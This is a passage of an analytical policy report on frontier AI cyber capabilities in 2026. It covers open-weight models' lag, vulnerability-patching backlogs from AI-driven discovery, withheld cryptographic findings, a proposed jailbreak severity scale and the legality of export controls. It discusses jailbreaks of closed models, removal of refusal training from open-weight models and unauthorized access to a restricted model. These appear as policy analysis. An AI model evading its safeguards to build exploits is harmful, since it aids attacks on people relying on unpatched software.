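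AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, analysing a finished program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

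The second kind of test used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly 7 months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out 7 months earlier and was not the best closed model at the time. AISI had fewer ranges than short tasks and trusts this comparison less. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long job.

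The open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run on a range (100 million tokens) | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

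An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help a lot on tasks where the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it fails at the same step every time. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices, and other hosting companies may charge more or less.

American tests produced similar results. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, also a lag of 4 months, but level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. In the spring, it had put DeepSeek V4-Pro about 8 months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while AISI found a lag of 5 months on short cyber tasks. Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the leaders in some security work than in general, but the evidence is only suggestive because the agencies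 used different tests.

AISI measured the lag by comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag had stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. At the same lag, attackers would have an open-weight model equal to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against such forecasts because its results do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps. Kimi K3's performance gives some support to the warning, since it came out three months after Mythos Preview and could not finish the exploits that the best closed models often could.

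The measurements could also overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Whatever its exact length, the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare.

### What people can use in practice

The table groups the tests by task. It includes only models with published results on each task, so a developer not listed for a task may still have the ability.

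| Capability | Models that have shown it | Open-weight models | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in isolated code | All eight of AISLE's models on FreeBSD; GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 on the Amazon flaws | Yes, including very small ones | April to June 2026 |
| Finding unknown flaws in real software | Mythos models, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models | Yes in expert systems, by AISLE's account; unclear for a model working alone | April to September 2026 |
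| Avoiding false alarms | Mythos Preview is among the best | Uneven; most of AISLE's models failed on the repaired code | April to June 2026 |
| Building full browser exploits | Mythos models, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra | Not Kimi K3, in 41 attempts | July to September 2026 |
| Attacking a weakly defended network | Mythos Preview and at least four public closed models | Kimi K3, once in 10 attempts | April to July 2026 |
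| Attacking a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | No published comparison on Zero Energy | December 2026 |

Most of these tests measured closed models with some or all of their safeguards off. Someone who buys GPT-6.2 Astra does not get the model that beat Zero Energy. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then tightened its safeguards for high-risk security work and added checks for anyone who wants fuller access. Treating every high-scoring public model as equivalent to Mythos therefore exaggerates what an ordinary user can do with that model. The comparison is fairer for the flaws in Amazon's report, because developers generally mean to allow their models to recognise and repair known flaws.

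Open-weight models have much weaker protections. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused any of 10 exploit-building tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusal training. For an attacker who can't get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards, Kimi K3 may be more useful than a much stronger closed model.

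Running Kimi K3, however, takes about 2.8 terabytes of memory (2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each), far more than an ordinary computer has. An intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can rent suitable machines, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. A beginner is more likely to use a hosting company's version, and the host can keep records and close accounts. The small models that recognised the FreeBSD flaw need far less hardware, but their false alarms are the hardest for a beginner to sort out.

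## What a delay is worth, and to whom

Restricting a model keeps it from attackers only until they can get something comparable. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, it expected many other developers to have models of Mythos' class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that restriction only delays attackers. The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it.

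### From discovery to an installed repair

A flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software install a patch. First, someone has to find the flaw and report it, and the maintainers have to write, test and release the patch. Suppose finding a flaw takes one month, reporting and patching it takes three, and installing the patch takes most users two more, for a total of six months. If defenders get a restricted model seven months before attackers get an equally capable one, they would finish with a month to spare, but with a lead of only four months, they would still have two months of installing to do when attackers caught up.

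In the four-month case, the patch comes out just as attackers get the stronger model. They could turn the patch into an attack within hours, while most users are still unprotected. With a seven-month head start, attackers can still study the patch before everyone has installed it, but only with weaker tools.

The six months are only an example, and defenders differ enormously. The table adds three other invented cases, with all times in months.

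| Defender | Find | Report and repair | Install | Total | Finished in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | With seven months, not four |
| A company repairing its own website | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | With either |
| Users of a volunteer project with a long backlog | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 | With neither |
| A hospital that installs updates once a year | 1 | 3 | Up to 12 | Up to 16 | Perhaps with neither |

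Each month of a head start is more valuable when maintainers have a backlog of flaws to repair. Suppose a search finds 1,000 flaws in a program whose maintainers can repair 100 a month. If finding the flaws takes the first month and installing patches takes the last two, a seven-month head start leaves four months for repairs, enough to fix 400 flaws. A four-month head start leaves one month, enough to fix 100. The maintainers would have to work four times as fast to repair 400 flaws in that month.

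### What Glasswing has found and repaired

By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic gave no total for how many of these flaws the partners had repaired, but one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This fits Mosk's finding that the large US firms with access disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to repair them.

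Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the flaws already patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time.

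In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier wrote of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found that "almost none of them has been patched" and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of known patches: most of its reports were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before it publishes details, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded.

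The part about the 90 days can be tested against later figures. The table compares the May version of Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the November version (Anthropic, 2026). It covers flaws of every severity. The candidate figure for May comes from Anthropic's progress report.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
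|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 90-day window had closed by late August for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. In November, Anthropic still knew of only 629 patches in total. Even if all of them had fixed flaws from the May group, about 60% of that group would have had no known patch, so the 90-day window can't be the main explanation. Part of the gap may be due to unannounced patches, or to false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without checking them first.

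Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no new ones arrived. A seven-month head start beginning with the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended on 7 November, five days after these figures. By then maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them and fewer than 2% of the candidates.

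Maintainers account for only part of the delay. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%). Only 1,862 flaws had gone to maintainers after such a review, so roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws were apparently still waiting. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all. According to its dashboard guide, it also considers how many reports a maintainer already has when deciding whom to contact. Giving the model to more people would not shorten this queue unless some of them also checked reports and wrote patches.

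Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with about 3 a day for the open-source flaws. Many of the customers' flaws may have been easier to repair, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code without going through volunteers. The customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so they did not need access to Mythos.

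Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, checked Anthropic's numbers when the project was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest, though still very large.

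### The Linux kernel

OpenAI has published results from an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and much of the internet. The system used GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI reserves for approved customers, to look for flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. It identified 1,724 flaws and used 948 of them to gain administrator access in tests, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). At least 10 of the techniques it used were previously unknown.

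The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each flaw the system could exploit. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* says the system also generated patches for all 948. The technology site TechRadar overstated this in a headline saying that OpenAI had "found and patched" them. Human researchers had to review the flaws and proposed fixes before reporting them. The kernel's maintainers then have to accept each fix, the organisations that package Linux have to distribute it, and machine owners have to install it.

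OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly, but they were busy before its reports arrived. In late August, Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reported a count of CVEs, entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed" by the discoveries.

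The kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any bug that might conceivably affect security, normally only once a fix exists. The thousands of entries therefore represent fixes, many of them for bugs that no attacker would bother with. Linux has many paid developers, which probably helps it keep producing patches where a volunteer project would stall. But the people who run Linux have to decide which of almost 2,000 fixes they need most urgently, and the CVE count does not show how many people have installed them.

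### How long a flaw stays secret

A head start is worth less if attackers already know about the flaws. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the flaws in OpenAI's Linux work were being publicly discussed. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expects this to happen more often as unreported findings get older.

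At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest held in the spring, researchers compete for prizes by exploiting flaws that a product's makers have not yet fixed. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The most likely explanation is that several entrants were relying on the same flaw, although some may have had other reasons to withdraw.

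If so, several people had found the flaw independently and kept quiet about it, and a single patch stopped all their attacks. This makes quick repairs more valuable than a simple count of patches suggests. It also makes leaving thousands of confirmed flaws in a queue risky, because other people have more time to find them.

### Attacks so far

The best-documented attack involving a restricted model is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. SecurityWeek reports that the attack exploited a Linux kernel vulnerability, which the US cybersecurity agency added to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The agency recommended that organisations patch it by 30 August. SecurityWeek found no other reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

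The incident is good evidence that such a model can attack real systems, but not that restricting customers' access fails. The group that got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors is more relevant to that question. It proved that outsiders can gain access to a restricted model, though this doesn't prove that they attacked anyone with it.

Mosk found no sign that attackers were exploiting the extra flaws that Glasswing's large technology firms disclosed. Supporters of restriction can argue that the delay is working, but attackers may not have needed those flaws, because stolen passwords and old, unpatched software still get them into many organisations. Exploitation may also have been missed, since some attacks go unnoticed for months. The evidence so far is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

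At the historical rate of 5 to 6%, attackers would eventually exploit about 220 to 270 of the 4,458 flaws still open in Anthropic's November figures. The number could be much lower, since some reports are false alarms and many flaws are minor. It could also be higher, because the historical rate comes from a time when building an exploit usually took an expert days or weeks. An attacker with a model like GPT-6 Cyber could try to exploit flaws for about $1,270 each, including ones that were never worth the effort before. Keeping attackers from building exploits this way for a few months is therefore probably worth more than keeping them from finding flaws, which they can already do with models on sale to the public.

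### Who misses the head start

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos after the June expansion. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme would have reached about one in a thousand.

Many others benefit without access. Anyone who uses Firefox, for example, gets Mozilla's repairs through an ordinary update. Anthropic chose its new partners partly for this reason. Many of them supply software that other organisations and governments rely on, and they included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

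Organisations gain much less if they depend on software that nobody in the programme examines. A town may run its water billing on a program that a local firm wrote fifteen years ago, and a clinic may use a specialised product with a few hundred customers. These programs are less tempting targets than a browser, but their obscurity will protect them less once attackers have a cheap tool that can search any code.

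Small open-source projects can even be worse off during the head start if reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix the bugs. A report that includes a tested patch may save a volunteer work, but a long list of unchecked suspicions can take evenings to sort through. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users". Expert review of the findings helps a volunteer much more than access to a restricted model.

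Poorer organisations tend to have more trouble getting repairs installed. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw, but a device with its own copy of the library stays exposed until its maker issues an update and the owner installs it. Makers of cheap devices often stop issuing updates after a few years.

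A head start, however long, won't protect a device that will never get a patch. Its owner has to replace it or protect the network around it. Anthropic similarly recommends that everyone use secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, because these help even when a patch arrives late. An organisation without security staff will find these measures hard too, but it doesn't need access to a restricted model to take them.

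Governments and companies outside the United States started late. Besides Anthropic itself, the eleven launch partners it named in April were all American, and the programme expanded widely abroad only in June. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. That lowers the risk of theft, but it delays or excludes organisations with poor security, which may need the help most.

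The US order then cut off every partner's access to Mythos 5, and American organisations regained it first. Nineteen days without the model would use up about a sixth of a four-month head start, but the partners probably lost less than that because the order did not cover Mythos Preview. The harm to foreign defenders' trust in American suppliers lasts longer.

### Withholding a finding

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They faced a harder version of the problem Anthropic had met with HAWK, the signature scheme that Mythos Preview weakened before anyone had deployed it. The companies found the new weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before announcing them. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their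 methods secret.

The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the discovery did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The news site The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

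The discoverer of a single weakness can publish the details once enough people have protected themselves, but a withheld model could go on to find thousands of other weaknesses, so no single repair makes it safe to release. Keeping a finding secret also burdens ordinary users very little, because nobody loses a tool they were using for other work. Security researchers have long accepted such secrecy for a limited time. Anthropic normally publishes details of a software flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

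Those deadlines suit a program whose maintainers can release a patch. A widely used algorithm has no single maintainer, and if it is unsound, everyone who uses it has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, so the two organisations that know most about the problem may need almost seven months from the announcement. Smaller organisations will probably need longer. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

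The secret may not last that long. Two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third could do the same, and other developers can infer from the announcement that the search is worth paying for. If either company released its model, customers might also use it to repeat the work, which would be hard to block with a classifier. So keeping the finding secret may also require holding back the model for a while.

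Secrecy also favours those who are told first. The US government had time to prepare before anyone else knew, and Britain learned the substance from a US briefing. A government without close ties to Washington may know only what the companies announced. It can still start moving to the newer standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak, but it cannot judge which of its systems to change first.

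Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for much of this, which was Schneier's complaint about Glasswing. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, is a partial remedy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the written details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the text has not changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or that Anthropic warned everyone who needed to know.

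## What standard and what law could justify withdrawing a model

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, officials and Anthropic had not agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Lutnick also had no law written for the purpose, so he used export controls. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, and members of Congress have proposed laws giving the government explicit powers over the most advanced models.

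### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which, according to Quartz (2026), it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

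| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Highest if it gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
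| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Full score if it is public; zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0, however broad or easy it is. Unreliable results lower the capability gain score, since an attacker who has to pick out the few good answers still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

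The total sets the minimum level. An assessor may assign a higher one, for example if the jailbreak has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer cannot fix the weakness soon.

A rating can change while the model stays the same, so it is valid only for the date it was made. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that makes a model find the flaw gets a higher rating in December 2021 but level 0 today. Ratings can also rise suddenly, because a secret technique gets a full score for discoverability once somebody posts it online.

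Amazon's bypass would probably have been level 0 on this scale. Eight other models produced the same exploit demonstration, so by Anthropic's account there was no capability gain. But that comparison involved only known or planted flaws, and an official could reasonably ask whether the technique would also have helped Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could. If so, the other axes would have counted too. The technique took only days to find, and Katie Moussouris soon described it in public. Testers could have settled much of this by trying the technique on harder flaws, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether the jailbreak was "serious".

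Because the scale adds its scores together, a widely known technique with a small gain could rate as high as a secret one with a much larger gain. The draft sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model. It also names no independent assessor, and a developer that rates its own jailbreaks has an incentive to find that the capability gain is zero.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving that job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on other developers' models. They would judge each jailbreak on its universality, depth, what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Depth means whether it works for a single answer, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate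 axis for depth, although a jailbreak that lasts through a long intrusion is much more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer.

CNAS also wants the government to match its response to the severity of the problem. The options range from patching the jailbreak, through broader fixes to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The government could also help protect the systems attackers are likely to target. If officials had followed such a list in June, they would have had to explain why nothing milder than a worldwide licence requirement was enough.

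Anthropic asked for criticism of its scale and still labels it an early draft. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December, and no government or rival developer appears to have publicly adopted the scale.

### Measuring against other models

The zero-gain rule protects a developer from punishment for something that every competitor's model can do. It is also practical, because withdrawing one of nine equivalent models leaves attackers with the other eight. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, took a similar approach by excluding model outputs that were already public elsewhere in comparable form.

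A test that compares each new model with the best earlier one can miss large cumulative gains, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten companies in turn release a model that is 10% better at building exploits than the best one before it, and assessors treat a 10% gain as too small to matter. All ten models pass, but the last is about 2.6 times as capable as the best model before the series began (1.1^10). After twenty such releases, the figure is about 6.7. The eighth release would have exceeded a fixed limit set at twice the starting level.

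The comparison with other models is still a good measure of what the government would achieve by withdrawing one model. Withdrawing the tenth model in the example would take away only the last 10%, because attackers could still use the ninth. But the comparison cannot show whether the combined gains across the whole series exceed what defenders can cope with. Anyone who thinks they do would need a rule that covers all developers and applies before models are released, because nobody can recall open-weight models.

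A relative standard also rewards carelessness, because a developer can point to a rival's badly protected model and argue that its own adds no further risk. Cautious developers must then choose between losing customers and loosening their restrictions.

The result also depends heavily on which models the baseline includes. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench was 1.4 times that of GPT-5.5, a closed model anyone could pay to use, and 2.7 times that of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model anyone could download. A fair baseline would include everything open-weight models can do, but only what an attacker can get closed models to do despite their safeguards. What an attacker can get from a closed model is harder to measure, and it changes whenever the developer updates a classifier.

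### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold depends on whether a model can do certain dangerous things, regardless of what its rivals can do. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities is the best-known example. Such a threshold avoids the problem of the rising baseline, since a series of small steps will eventually reach it. But when GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI only delayed its release while strengthening the safeguards. Triggering more protection is a sensible use for a threshold, but it is very different from a ban.

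Such a threshold can shift over time. OpenAI's account of Astra refers to attacks on many well-protected systems, and what counts as well protected will change. A model that met the description in September 2026 might not meet it two years later if software makers repair enough flaws and strengthen their defences, while a weaker model could meet it if they fall behind.

Measuring is also difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules and warned that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Existing tests can quickly stop being useful. Astra would have exceeded a legal limit of, say, 80% on the original version of ExploitBench, but not on the version with newer flaws.

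Finally, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Once an open-weight model has crossed it, withholding closed models at the same level does little to stop attackers and still deprives defenders of those models. The regulator would then have to raise the threshold, which brings back the problem of the rising baseline, although a public decision at least lets people object.

The two kinds of standard work better together. A fixed threshold can identify the models that need strong safeguards, and a comparison with other tools can show how urgent a gap in those safeguards is. Withdrawal is easiest to justify when a model is above the threshold, a jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and the developer can't close the gap quickly. In June, Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a new classifier, but the government published no evidence that attackers had gained anything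 from the jailbreak.

### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for exports that previously required none. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national in the world.

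The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will obtain an item.

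The second ground fits the order badly because the rule concerns the intelligence services of a few countries, but the order also shut out people with no link to them, such as a nurse in Portugal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

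The order also relied on the deemed-export rule, under which showing controlled chip designs to a French colleague in California counts as an export to France. The rule covers releases of technology and source code to foreigners other than U.S. permanent residents. It makes sense for knowledge, which people can take home with them, but whether it makes sense for a chatbot depends on what the user receives.

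### Whether using a model is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, set out three things the government might be controlling. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it became weaker the further the order reached.

The strongest case concerns the model's weights, or parameters, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might need some of them to fix the problem that worried officials.

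The government could also try to control dangerous answers. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would come closest to restricting one capability, since it would leave most answers unrestricted. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items the models would help someone build.

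The letter covered any use of the model, and this is where the government's case is weakest. The Commerce Department has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on and which were still on the department's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that the department doesn't already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

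The *Harvard Law Review* essay reaches a similar conclusion based on the meaning of "release". The department explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count as a release, and neither does potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign company can distill the model by training a copy on its answers, so access to the answers begins to look like access to the technology. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code controlled technology, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation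 shouldn't make a model's answers controlled technology either. The comparison is good but not perfect, because large-scale distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing a big program by hand, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do it.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument fits poorly with the others, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed the model to customers if they never receive it.

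Other laws would not have been much easier to use. The Biden administration had added a category for model weights to the export-control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The president can restrict many foreign transactions under emergency economic powers, which already support limits on some cloud services for Russia. But those powers exclude "informational materials", and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify.

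Judging by the published arguments, the critics have the better reading of the rules on remote use. Reddie raises the underlying difficulty when he asks whether a system built to control things can govern capabilities. Export law regulates what crosses a border and who receives it, but the dispute over Fable 5 was about what people could make the model do, which does not depend on where they were born.

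### Review by other departments and by a court

According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told the House committee that there was no interagency review because "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review licence applications. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to let one Canadian programmer use Fable 5, more departments would have had a formal say in that application than in the letter that cut off everyone.

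Kessler's answer is consistent with how the letters normally work. Speed and secrecy are useful when a shipment of chips is about to leave for a suspicious customer, and a mistake then blocks one sale. They are much harder to defend when a letter takes a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. When another member asked about rules and enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

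One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion said it had lost its main development tool overnight and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

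Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether using a model remotely is an export. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes the firm's lawyer as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was arguing for her client, but she is right that the question stayed open. The department could use the same theory again, and an order that lasts less than three weeks can seriously damage a business and still end before a court can rule on it.

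### The precedent of "intrusion software"

Export controls had unintentionally restricted defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement through which governments coordinate their export controls, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins and coordinating defence, as Moussouris recalls in her June post for Luta Security. A researcher could have needed a licence to send a foreign company proof of a flaw in its product, and the flaw would have stayed unfixed while the researcher waited.

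Moussouris served in the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and eventually won exemptions for defensive activity. Citing that experience, she warns that the controls on Fable 5 would do the same harm to defenders without hindering attackers. She was less gloomy during the earlier dispute. Yang's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Software Export Controls* describes the turmoil that the Commerce Department's proposed version of the rules caused among security researchers, but reports Moussouris's view that the situation was less dire than outsiders believed.

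The two cases have the same basic flaw. The officials who drafted the 2013 controls described a kind of software, but defenders turned out to handle the same software as attackers. The later exemptions instead described what people do with it, such as disclosing a vulnerability. Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 follow a similar approach, with incident response permitted and malware development forbidden.

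The precedent is also somewhat encouraging for people who want controls, because governments corrected the text on experts' advice without abandoning the idea of controlling intrusion tools. But the correction took years. The Commerce Department had also published a proposal that researchers could criticise, whereas nobody outside the government could comment on the June letter before it took effect. An exemption for defenders would also be harder to apply to an AI model, because a classifier has to judge a request within moments rather than review a licence application in which a researcher describes her project.

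### What newer rules would control

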